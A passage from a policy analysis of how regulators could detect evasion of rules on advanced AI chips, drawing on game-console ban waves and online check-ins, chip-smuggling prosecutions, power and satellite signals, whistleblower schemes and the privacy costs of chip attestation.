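Some sites have no outside connection. As the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out, they could use audits or company statements instead, but these take more work or require more trust. MIT Technology Review reported that delay checks were the hardest of the bill's options to evade, and that a September 2026 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found them also the cheapest, according to Infobae.

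Foster's original 2025 plan would also have stopped unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify that licence before it could connect. An owner who ignored that check would lose the use of the chip, whereas under the current bill an owner who ignores a location request loses nothing until somebody follows up.

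## Game consoles and online check-ins: detecting devices modified offline

Game console makers sell millions of locked devices to people who may want to unlock them. Like the AI chips described earlier, a console checks signatures so that it runs only software its maker has approved. The owner keeps the console at home for years and can open it in private, and the maker mostly learns of a modification when the console connects to the maker's online service.

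Many consoles never connect to an online service. In November 2009, Microsoft's Xbox Live had more than 20 million active subscribers, more than two-thirds of Xbox 360 owners, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Xbox Live chief on banning modders and browsing Facebook photos*. Up to 10 million owners were therefore not using it.

### How a ban wave works

When a console signs in, its maker can check it for signs of modification. Microsoft's terms of service, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, allowed the company to send data or software to a console "for the express purpose of detecting an unauthorized modification". The maker can ban a suspicious console immediately or wait for a ban wave, in which it records suspicious consoles, leaves them connected for weeks or months, and then bans them all at about the same time.

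The delay hides which sign of modification the maker detected. If a console loses its connection minutes after the owner changes something, the change is the obvious explanation. If the ban comes ten months later, the owner has since played dozens of games and installed several updates, and any of these could have exposed the console. Talking to other banned owners doesn't help much either, because they all lost access together after doing different things at different times.

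To maintain this secrecy, the maker has to let known cheats carry on. Suppose people modify 1,000 consoles a month from January, and all show the same sign when they connect. If the maker bans them immediately, the people selling the modification might need two months to identify the sign and remove it. The maker then catches 2,000 consoles that year and misses 10,000, which are online for a combined 50,000 months by the end of December. If the maker waits until then to ban anyone, it catches all 12,000, but only after a combined 72,000 months online. Waiting therefore allows an extra 22,000 console-months in the first year, but the 10,000 consoles missed under immediate bans would make up that difference in just over two months of the next year.

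A long wait also weakens deterrence. A 25-year-old player told the BBC, in *Xbox user*, that he knew he might lose access for using pirated games but hadn't heard of it happening to anyone in two years. He learned that Microsoft had banned his console when he signed in to play a new game.

A regulator of AI chips could rarely wait as long as a console maker before acting. A forbidden training run on 4,000 H100s might take 30 days, so an owner could finish twelve between ban waves a year apart. But waiting a few days could be useful, because inspectors could visit every suspected data centre on the same morning.

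### The Xbox Live bans of November 2009

Microsoft warned on 13 November 2008 that it would permanently exclude modified Xbox 360 consoles from Xbox Live. Silicon UK reported that the service's director of programming wrote on 4 November 2009 that Microsoft was actively banning them. The bans became front-page news the following week, when Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 came out. According to MCV's *Xbox pirate ban hits headlines*, The Guardian described them as part of a sweep that Microsoft made every November.

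Microsoft never said how many consoles it had banned. The Register's *Microsoft boots modders off Xbox Live* (2009) repeated a figure of 600,000 that was circulating online, and MCV's unnamed sources gave a range of 600,000 to one million. Marc Whitten, who ran Xbox Live, denied the higher figure in an interview with VentureBeat.

| Number banned | Who gave it | Share of 20 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
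| "A small percentage" | Microsoft | Not stated |
| 600,000 | Online reports | 3% |
| Up to 1 million | MCV's unnamed sources | 5% |
| Not a million | Marc Whitten | Probably under 5% |

The Register also could not find out whether Microsoft had made the bans in a few days or over the whole life of the service. According to Game Developer, Microsoft had used the same phrase, "a small percentage", about an earlier wave of bans, when the service had 14 million members, so outsiders can't tell from these statements whether modification was becoming more or less common. Microsoft may have had a good reason to be vague, since an exact figure would have helped sellers of modifications estimate how many of their customers had escaped the bans.

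Some outside evidence came from the second-hand market. EFF thought the many banned consoles for sale online pointed to a large number of bans. Alexander (2009), in *Amid Class Action Suit Reports, Microsoft Defends Xbox Live Modded Console Bans*, found numerous recent listings by searching for "banned" on the classified-advertising site Craigslist in New York. The total number of bans can't be worked out from such listings, because some owners kept their banned consoles and others may have sold theirs without mentioning the ban.

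The consoles also remained in use. One London seller told the BBC, in *Gamers warned over used consoles*, that buyers didn't mind the ban because online play cost £5 a month and some only wanted to play alone. A ban can therefore leave a modified console in use where its maker can no longer observe it.

Abington IP, a law firm, suggested that Microsoft had delayed the bans until the affected players had bought Modern Warfare 2 and Halo 3: ODST, released less than two months earlier, and had paid for more months of Xbox Live. MTLR's *Microsoft Bans 'Modded' XBoxes from XBox Live* (2009), a law-review blog post, doubted that the claim would succeed. Still, a company that enforces a rule against its own customers can gain by choosing when to enforce it. A chip manufacturer would face a similar temptation if it could collect payment for a large order before reporting the buyer.

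### What a count of banned consoles leaves out

Suppose owners have modified 100,000 consoles. Of these, 30% ever connect, and the maker detects 80% of the ones that do:

100,000 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 24,000

The maker knows only the last number. It can estimate the 80% detection rate by modifying some consoles itself and connecting them, and then calculate that about 30,000 modified consoles have been online. But it can't learn from its connection records that these are only 30% of all modified consoles, because the other 70,000 do not appear there. Its estimate of the total therefore depends heavily on the percentage it assumes.

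| Assumed share of modified consoles that connect | Total implied by 24,000 detections |
|---|---|
| 60% | 50,000 |
| 30% | 100,000 |
| 10% | 300,000 |

People who have modified a console have a reason to stay offline that other owners don't, so the maker can't assume that modified consoles connect at the same rate as all consoles. If it made that assumption and two-thirds of all consoles connected, as was roughly true of the Xbox 360, it would estimate 45,000 modified consoles, less than half the true number.

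Detections can also fall while the number of modified consoles stays the same. After the maker bans the 24,000, another 6,000 modified consoles still connect. If no more consoles are modified and the maker finds a new sign that exposes 80% of those 6,000, the next wave of bans catches 4,800. Detections fall by 80%, although all 100,000 modified consoles may still be in use.

False detections, by contrast, raise the count. If 10 million unmodified consoles also connect and the maker wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it bans 10,000 innocent owners and counts 34,000 detections instead of 24,000.

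To estimate what share of modified consoles connect, someone has to find and examine modified consoles without relying on their connections. A console maker can't send inspectors into randomly chosen homes. Some shops examine used consoles, and the British chain Game told the BBC that it rejected any with a broken anti-tamper seal, but owners who know this will sell their modified consoles elsewhere.

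A chip regulator could do better by choosing chips to inspect from the factory's list of serial numbers, which includes chips that never answer remote requests. Suppose inspectors find 50 tampered chips this way, and 15 of them had answered such requests in the past year. The estimated share of tampered chips that are connected is then about 30%, although with only 50 chips the true figure could easily be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

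### A flaw that Nintendo could not repair

In April 2018 the researcher Kate Temkin and a hacking group called fail0verflow disclosed a flaw in the Nvidia processor inside Nintendo's Switch console. They had reportedly told Google, Nintendo and Nvidia about it roughly three months earlier, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*.

The flaw was in the boot ROM, the permanent code that the processor runs first when it starts. It let an attacker bypass the check on the console's firmware, according to *TID-220*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of threats to devices. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*, the American government's record of the flaw, says that an attacker needs physical access to the device, but a console's owner always has that.

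Temkin believed that every Switch made by then had the flaw. The factory could make small corrections to the boot ROM, but nobody could change it afterwards, according to The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018). Nintendo had sold 17.79 million consoles by the end of March 2018, according to NDTV's *Nintendo Switch sales hit 17.79 million units since launch*. By July, a Switch hacker had reported that some new consoles in shops no longer had the flaw, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) quotes Ars Technica's explanation that Nintendo could not apply this correction to consoles it had already sold.

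Nintendo could still control access to its online services. It was banning consoles it caught online with pirated games, according to TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units*. These bans limited what owners could gain from the flaw, but they had no effect on consoles that stayed offline.

A similar flaw in an AI chip could undermine the audit as well as the rule. The first code a chip runs often measures the firmware for later attestations, so an owner who controls that code may be able to make altered firmware look approved. The regulator would then have to rely on evidence from outside the chip.

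### Immediate bans on the Switch 2

Nintendo seems to have acted much faster with the Switch 2, released in June 2025. Twelve days after the launch, Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts* collected reports from users who lost access to online services after inserting a cartridge that can hold copied games. GAMINGbible (2025) linked the bans to changes Nintendo made to its user agreement before the launch. BGR's *Nintendo Switch 2 Bans* later described the ban as immediate.

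Users therefore easily worked out that the cartridge was the cause. Nintendo gave up the secrecy that a ban wave would have provided, but within two weeks anyone reading the news knew that using the cartridge could get them banned. This probably deterred many more people than a ban wave the following year would have.

According to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*, owners of banned consoles could still play offline, but they could no longer play online, download from Nintendo's shop or save their progress online. A factory reset did not lift the ban.

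Nintendo was detecting the cartridge, not piracy itself. GamesRadar+'s *Nintendo doesn't seem to like Switch 2 owners using cartridges* (2025) reported that one user told followers a test console lost access after running only legal copies of the user's own games. Another user was banned after buying four second-hand games that turned out to be clones. Nintendo lifted that ban within hours of seeing photographs of the cartridges and the original advertisement, according to International Business Times' *Nintendo Lifts Wave Of Switch 2 Console Bans After Reported System Fault*.

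Nintendo does not appear to have published a count of these bans either. It had sold 17.37 million Switch 2 consoles by the end of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Nintendo Switches to a Custom NVIDIA Tegra for the Switch 2* (2026), so even a ban rate of 0.1% would mean about 17,000 banned consoles.

On 5 September 2026, owners who said they had used only legitimate games began to see the same error code. Nintendo's support page *Error Codes* says the code means a permanent ban for breaking the user agreement. TecnoAndroid's *Nintendo Switch 2 bloccata online* (2026) reported cases from the United States, Britain, South Korea, Singapore and Hong Kong. Many owners had regained access by 7 September, several of them after only restarting the console.

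The cause is still uncertain. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* and Notebookcheck reported that support staff blamed a server fault. TecnoAndroid points out that Nintendo had made no public statement and that this explanation comes from private messages users passed on. According to International Business Times, one support agent had at first blamed illegal software. For a day or two, some owners could not use downloaded games they had paid for, and at least one member of Nintendo's staff may have assumed they were guilty.

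These mistakes came to light within hours because lawful owners complained. Nobody outside Nintendo learned how many modified consoles the same system had missed.

### Making the device check in

A maker can leave fewer devices unchecked by requiring each one to go online periodically to keep working. In 2013, Microsoft planned to require the Xbox One to connect once every 24 hours. A day without internet access would have stopped even games on disc from working, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft does an Xbox 180 on Xbox One DRM, always-on policies*.

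Customers had recent reason to distrust required online check-ins. Roese and Meagher's business-school case study, *Xbox One*, calls the 2013 release of SimCity, a game that required a constant connection, a disaster. The Diplomat's *Microsoft's Xbox 180* (2013) describes customers complaining on message boards and promising to buy Sony's rival PlayStation 4 instead.

Microsoft withdrew the plan on 19 June 2013, before the console went on sale. *Microsoft abandons Xbox One online check and game sharing restrictions* (Chester, 2013) reported that owners would have to connect once to set up the console and could then play games on disc without ever connecting again. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's U-turn on the Xbox One shows it's open to change*, they also lost promised benefits, including access to their whole library from anywhere and the ability to share their games with a group of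 up to ten. The episode is evidence about what customers will accept, but because the daily check never came into use, it provides no evidence about how well such a check would have worked against modified consoles.

Check-ins have since returned on personal computers. In 2026 hackers claimed to have fully cracked Denuvo, a program that protects games from copying and tampering. Its developer and the publisher 2K then reportedly added a check every 14 days to some games, according to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*. Each game's authorisation expires after two weeks, and the game won't start again until it gets a new one from Denuvo's server. Operation Sports explains that this makes the protection harder to bypass because the reply has to come from the server. 2K thus moved from local protection, which had apparently failed, to something close to an expiring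 licence.

Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) criticises 2K for using an update to add an online check to NBA 2K25, NBA 2K26 and Marvel's Midnight Suns, games that people had already bought. It also reports claims that the shop pages and licence agreements didn't properly disclose the change. Operation Sports expected the check to mainly affect people with portable devices or unreliable connections, who could be locked out of a game they had bought.

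Sony caused similar alarm in April 2026, when PlayStation owners noticed a 30-day timer on newly bought digital games. PlayStation's support staff appeared to confirm a recurring check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sony rolls out 30-day online DRM check-in for PlayStation digital games* (2026). Sony then said that each game needed only one online check, after which the licence was permanent (Game File's *Sony clarifies recent PlayStation DRM update*). A single check burdens lawful users much less than a recurring one, but it can't detect modifications the owner makes later.

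The interval also determines how many devices stop working when the maker's server fails. Suppose devices renew only when their authorisation expires, and the server is down for two days. With a 24-hour check, every device stops. With a 14-day check, about one in seven does, and with a 90-day licence, about one in 45. Devices that renew a week early would all keep working, because each would still have at least five days left when the server came back. A regulator who wants expiring licences on AI chips should therefore allow early renewal, since a server fault like the one reported at Nintendo could otherwise stop compliant data centres.

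### What a data centre loses by staying offline

A console ban works because many players want the maker's online service. The player who spoke to the BBC said playing online with friends was the whole point of his Xbox. But someone who only plays alone loses little. An AI developer with a secret training cluster may be in a similar position, because training needs no connection to the manufacturer.

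A developer that sells access to its models needs an internet connection, but it can serve customers without letting the chips exchange messages with a regulator. For an offline ban to affect a chip owner as much as it affects an online gamer, the regulator would have to control something else the owner needs, such as licence renewals or the supply of new chips.

Competition limited what Microsoft could demand of its customers, because they could choose a PlayStation instead. A law that required check-ins for every advanced AI chip would leave buyers fewer alternatives, so the regulator could require stricter checks. Mistakes would also matter more, because a wrongly blocked owner couldn't simply switch to another supplier.

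Console makers are also unusually free to punish users without explanation. Microsoft's terms reserved "complete and sole discretion" over the service, and EFF complained that the terms gave users no right of appeal. An owner with $300 million of AI chips would go to court and demand to see the evidence. The regulator might then have to reveal the sign of tampering that it had kept secret by waiting to act.

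## Finding evasion from signals outside the chip

Buying, shipping, powering and repairing an AI chip leaves traces in customs forms, electricity bills and repair orders. A regulator can look for these traces even if the chip sends no data to a verifier.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Innocent explanations | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs data, missing serial numbers, court cases | Diversion to another owner or country | Clerical errors, legal resale, scrapped chips | Months for records, a year or more for court cases |
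| Resale offers and prices | Diversion | Fraudulent offers, sales of legal second-hand chips | Days or weeks |
| Repair claims and firmware downloads | Where somebody services a chip | Repairs through a dealer, downloads through another country | Until the chip fails or needs an update |
| Power use, heat, satellite images | A large site | Other computing, other industry | Hours for a power meter, months for images |
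| Whistleblowers | Whatever an insider has seen, including tampering | Grudges, misunderstandings | Unpredictable |
| Published papers, model capabilities | Possible forbidden training | Better training methods, chips rented abroad | Months after training |

### The American smuggling cases

The best-documented cases of diversion come from American courts. In October 2025, a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the owner and others falsified shipping papers and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. In a related case, prosecutors allege that workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and that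 the export forms described the chips as generic computer parts, which would have hidden them from a customs officer searching the forms for Nvidia chips.

The seller's records contained a better clue. When Hao Global agreed to buy 7,032 chips, it had been dormant since 2014, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). An order of that size from a dormant company is worth investigating, although a lawful start-up might also have no trading history.

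A larger case followed in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged. One defendant, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* reports that Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

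The indictment also alleges that the defendants tried to defeat inspections by filling warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of servers already sent to China, before an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. They later used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Security cameras recorded Sun and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the dummies. An inspector who compared the stickers with a list might have concluded that every server was present. Trying to read the serial numbers electronically from running chips would have exposed the dummies at once.

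Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. In Florida, they charged two U.S. citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips illegally. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes another case, in which three people are accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand.

These cases reached the public late. The Houston exports began about 14 months before the court papers became public, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, 29 months before the charges. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, in 2024. The Justice Department was leading that investigation in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. If a forbidden training run takes 30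 days, a regulator who waits for an indictment will probably act only after many runs have finished.

### How many chips have reached China

Court cases give a minimum for the number of chips diverted, but working it out can require estimating from dollar values. Hao Global's contract was worth $160.8 million, or about $22,900 per chip. If the servers in the Super Micro case cost $40,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the machine, $510 million would have bought about 13,000 chips.

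The office of Senator Mike Rounds has cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At Hao Global's price, the combined minimum of $800 million would buy about 35,000 chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses a figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. This is the median estimate in a 2025 CNAS report, which gave a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

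| Basis | Chips | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global's contract | 7,032 ordered | Some exports were only attempts |
| $510 million of servers, at an assumed $40,000 per chip | About 13,000 | Covers a few weeks of one alleged scheme |
| Eight networks at $100 million each, at Hao Global's price | At least 35,000 | Counts only known networks, over an unstated period |
| CNAS's median estimate for 2024 | 140,000 | Very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand |

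The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, but the first three come from known schemes, while the last is meant to include schemes that nobody has exposed. At Hao Global's price, 140,000 chips would cost $3.2 billion. One alleged scheme involved buying $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, so a $3.2 billion total is plausible. Prosecutors have not said that all of those servers went to China, so the case does not confirm that total.

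Legal sales have made such estimates harder. In January 2026, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that the Trump administration would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China. Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), a tabloid account of congressional records, says the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Approved chips were not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. But if, for example, a tenth of the approved chips arrived and smugglers brought in 140,000 others, about 39% of the combined total would be legal. An investigator who finds an H200 in a Chinese data centre therefore needs its serial number and export records to determine whether it was smuggled.

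### Diverted chips and tampered chips

An estimate of diversion is a poor measure of how many owners have broken a rule inside the chip. The H100s and H200s in these cases had no link limit, so the smugglers diverted them without disabling one.

Now suppose the limit is compulsory on 100,000 chips. Smugglers divert 5,000 of them, and the new owners disable the limit on 200. Owners at declared sites disable it on another 800, none of which were diverted. The diversion rate is 5% and the evasion rate is 1%. A regulator who used the diversion rate as an estimate of evasion would overestimate it fivefold, and would miss 80% of the tampered chips by searching only for diverted ones.

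Under offline licensing, a smuggled chip that is still in use can also be a sign of evasion, because the chip still needs licence renewals. If it is running at full speed long after its last known licence ran out, somebody has probably bypassed the meter or forged a licence. To show this, an investigator needs the chip's serial number, the regulator's licence records and evidence that the chip is still in use. A smuggled chip with a link limit, by contrast, could run for years inside its pod without anyone having tampered with it.

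### Estimating the cases nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Analysts can also apply this method, called capture-recapture, to lists of smuggling cases.

Suppose prosecutors list 40 cases, journalists list 30, and 6 appear on both lists. Prosecutors have then found 6 of the journalists' 30 cases, or 20%. If they found the same share of all cases, their 40 cases are 20% of the total:

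estimated total = 40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different cases, so about 136 would remain undiscovered.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other list. But journalists read court filings. Suppose they learned of 4 of the 6 shared cases that way. Without those four, they found 26 cases independently, of which 2 were also on the prosecutors' list:

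estimated total = 40 × 26 / 2 = 520

The first estimate was much too low because copying made the prosecutors' list look more complete than it was. The estimate is also too low if prosecutors open investigations after reading the news, or if both groups tend to notice large schemes and miss small ones. It is too high if journalists avoid cases that are already in court.

Mistakes in matching cases also change the estimate. *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, a report by the news agency ANI in Asianet Newsable, mentions three Chinese nationals charged in November 2025 with smuggling chips through Thailand and Malaysia. This may be the Florida case, in which the Justice Department counted two Chinese nationals and two Americans. If a researcher fails to match one of the six shared cases, the estimate rises from 200 to 240. With so few matches, chance can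 also shift the estimate. Four matches would give 300, and nine would give 133.

Even a good estimate of the number of cases would not give the number of chips. One case may involve a few million dollars and another $2.5 billion, and the undiscovered cases may be smaller on average than the known ones.

### Resale offers, repairs and downloads

An advertisement for restricted chips can appear within days of a diversion. But some advertisements are fraudulent and others offer legal second-hand chips, so counting them gives a poor estimate of diversion, as it did for banned game consoles on Craigslist. A fall in the price of smuggled chips in China is also ambiguous, since smugglers may be bringing in more chips or legal sales may have reduced demand for smuggled ones.

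A regulator can learn more by buying a few of the chips on offer. Their serial numbers would identify the last declared owner, and a laboratory could check whether anyone had disabled the link limit. This is one of the few ways to examine a diverted chip without first finding the data centre that uses it.

Too few warranty claims can reveal that chips are missing from a declared site. If 5% of chips need a repair each year, an owner running 10,000 chips should need about 500 repairs, so a year without any warranty claims would be very suspicious. Dummy servers standing in for the missing chips would never generate a claim. The owner might have an innocent explanation, such as an in-house repair workshop or chips still in storage, which an inspector could check.

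A lack of claims from a country is much weaker evidence that no chips have gone there. Someone who buys a smuggled chip has good reason to use an independent workshop, which doesn't have to report serial numbers to anyone, instead of Nvidia.

Firmware downloads have a similar limitation. If the manufacturer requires a serial number for each download, a request from an unexpected country may reveal where the chip is serviced. But a multinational company may route its internet traffic through another country, and a smuggler can do the same to hide the chip's location. One person can also download a file and pass it on, as people did with the driver Nvidia withdrew in 2021. A regulator might wait months for a signal because owners download firmware only when they want an update.

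### Power, heat and satellite images

Large clusters are hard to hide from an electricity company. At 700 watts each, 4,000 H100s draw 2.8 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Smaller runs are easier to hide. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an older language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours per day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

A meter can show within hours that a site has started using much more power, and an analyst can use the consumption to estimate roughly how many operations the chips performed. Infrared images can reveal heat from an undeclared data centre. Ordinary satellite images may show a new building or substation before any chips arrive, which would give a regulator early warning. These images are less useful if the owner puts the chips in an existing factory that already uses a lot of power.

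None of these measurements shows what the chips are computing. Climate simulations and financial models can also use a lot of power for long periods. Ansari's April 2026 review found no published study of the false-positive rate for detecting training from power use, which is the share of sites not doing training that the method would wrongly flag.

The missing false-positive rate could determine whether the method is useful. Suppose a country has 1,000 sites with high power use, 10 of which are secretly training large models, and the method flags all 10. If it also flags 1% of the other 990, about half of the flagged sites are guilty. If it flags 10% of them, about 9% of the flagged sites are guilty, and inspectors would have to visit about 109 sites to find all 10.

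*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to detect, and as training over long distances improves, several small sites could replace one large one.

### Recognising training on a cooperative cloud

Cloud companies have more information than an electricity meter provides. Their billing records already show the type and number of chips each customer uses, and for how long. Ansari reports that software trained on records such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The software uses the whole cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and measurements from individual machines, such as how busy the processor cores and memory are.

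An accuracy of 95% can still produce many false alarms. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 1,000 of which are training, and the software that identifies training is right 95% of the time for both training and other jobs. It finds 950 of the training jobs but also flags 450 others, so about a third of the flagged jobs are not training. Most of the correctly flagged jobs would also be lawful, since a rule might forbid only very large runs.

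The 95% figure comes from users who were not trying to hide anything. Ansari found no systematic test against users who disguise training as other work, and accuracy falls when users split a training run among several cloud companies. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying workloads from power use and similar measurements is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to evade detection. The paper suggests that temporary access to the machine owner's code could help, because inspectors could then record how known jobs behave on those machines.

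Cloud companies could add up each customer's chip-hours, without seeing the customer's code or data, and issue a warning when the total reaches, say, half of a legal threshold. But a customer could stay below the warning level at each of three companies, so somebody would have to combine the companies' records. An owner who runs chips in a private data centre would not appear in these records.

### Whistleblowers

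Employees may know things that satellites cannot detect, such as whether the owner has disabled a link limit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore describes whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective for checking a wide range of claims.

The chance that someone reports evasion depends partly on how many people know about it. If each person has an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 64% with 20 people (1 − 0.95^20) and about 23% with five. Physical tampering with thousands of chips would probably involve many technicians, but a few engineers might be able to run a firmware attack. The regulator is therefore less likely to hear about firmware attacks, even though they spread more easily.

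Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2026), a whistleblower whose original information about illegal chip exports led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean. The bill would bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, would have 120 days to set up a secure reporting platform and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of any report it found credible.

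Whistleblower awards could be large. Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* mentions a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, a maker of chip-making equipment. An eligible whistleblower in a case that size could have received $25 million to $76 million. But an employee of a shell company that disappears before paying its fine would get nothing, so employees have the least incentive to report the companies that smugglers often use.

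More reports would not necessarily produce faster results. The head of BIS told Congress in July 2026 that its investigators already had more leads than they could handle. The administration has proposed raising the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and adding 370 staff. Without some increase in money or staff, rewards for reporting might add to the backlog, especially if they attract weak or mistaken claims.

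The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The wtfvote.us tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, then listed it as held at the desk, meaning it was waiting for the House to act. The page also records that a House committee had approved a companion bill 43 to 1 in April. In November, The Korea Times named three chip bills that senators had included in the annual defence bill. This bill was not among them, so it appears not to have become law. If the House has not passed it by the time a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

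The bill covers illegal exports. An engineer who reported a disabled link limit in a declared data centre would qualify for a reward only if the tampering also broke export law. A regulator of on-chip rules would therefore need a wider reward scheme.

### Published papers and model capabilities

A developer's own publications can also raise suspicion. A House committee concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its AI model, according to Asianet Newsable. Even if that is correct, it would not prove that anyone smuggled the chips into China, because a developer can rent chips in another country. The White House has added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to one of the bills before Congress.

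A model's capabilities are weaker evidence of evasion. A surprisingly good model may have come from a forbidden training run, or from a method that needs less computation. This evidence is also available only after training, and not at all if the developer keeps the model secret.

A technical paper can give more detail. Suppose a developer reports in a paper that it completed a run of 10^25 operations in 30 days on chips whose link limit should have made this impossible. The developer has either bypassed the limit or found a way to train over slow connections. In both cases the regulator learns that the rule no longer restricts training as intended, and an inspection could establish why.

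### Answering the four audit questions

Outside signals can sometimes show that a rule has failed. A regulator might find software on sale that removes the link limit, or buy a smuggled chip that never had the limit. Finding neither would be weak evidence that the rule is installed and still works, because a developer with a private method of evading it would not advertise it. The useful sources on whether somebody has tampered with a particular chip are a whistleblower and the chip itself. Most other signals only help inspectors decide where to look.

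These signals can't provide the evasion rate either, but they can help account for chips that random inspections miss. Suppose 95,000 chips are on the regulator's list, and random inspections suggest that owners have tampered with 0.2% of them, or 190. Outside evidence suggests that another 5,000 chips have disappeared. The evasion rate for all 100,000 chips is then between 0.19%, if every missing chip still has a working limit, and 5.19%, if none do. Better evidence about smuggling would improve the estimate of 5,000, but the regulator would have to examine some of the missing chips to narrow the range further.

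## What each audit feature costs in privacy

A regulator has to examine or query chips to narrow that range, and either way it learns something about their owners. One privacy problem is disclosure by design, the information an audit feature reveals even when everyone follows the rules. The other is function creep, in which an authority later uses the feature for a purpose owners never agreed to.

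| Design | What the verifier learns | What outsiders might infer | What a later law could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purely silent enforcement | Nothing | Nothing from the chip | Reporting, if the chip accepts new firmware |
| Random inspection | Who owns every listed chip and where it is, plus whatever inspectors see on site | Which sites have had a visit | More visits, cameras, interviews with staff |
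| On-device log | Past firmware, power gaps and blocked connections; operation counts if the verifier has the key | Busy and idle periods, if somebody steals the log | New kinds of entry, new searches of old entries |
| Attestation with a carried reader | Identity, firmware and settings on the day of the visit | Little beyond the visit itself | More details in each reply |
| Remote attestation | The same, plus network address and time of reply | Where the chips are and how many there are | More frequent requests, location, type of work |
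| Licence renewal | Which chips are in use, and roughly how much | Growth in the owner's computing | Conditions on who may use the chip |

### How much a monthly answer reveals

Suppose a chip sends one message a month, which states whether its link limit is on. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so a year of answers carries at most 12 bits, enough to distinguish 4,096 possible histories. If the answer is "yes" 99% of the time, the verifier could have guessed nearly all of it, and the average falls to about one bit a year:

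12 × [0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01)] ≈ 0.97 bits

The rest of the message can reveal far more. Identifying one chip among 100,000 takes about 17 bits, and the factory's records link that chip to a buyer. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the time of each monthly reply could carry up to 21 bits, or about 256 bits a year. Most of that would be noise, but if chips reply only when they are idle, the times show when training runs end. If 4,000 of these chips reply within the same minute, they were probably working on the same run.

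A chip's network address shows its rough location and may change if the owner moves or sells the chip. An internet provider or intelligence agency could learn this from the traffic without decrypting any answers. Hoefer warns that location checks could do more to reveal sensitive sites than to protect them, and that attackers would target the system.

Owners could prevent much of this by collecting the replies themselves and sending them in one file on a fixed date. The verifier would then not see when each chip replied or what its network address was, though it could still count the chips.

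Even a signature can carry hidden data. Many signature methods use a new random number each time, and a dishonest manufacturer could program the chip to use numbers that encode a secret. The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons discovered this problem in 1978, while studying a plan to let the Soviet Union count American missiles without learning which silos held them. A method that allows only one valid signature per message removes the problem, because the chip can't vary the signature to encode a secret.

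### Attestation without a name

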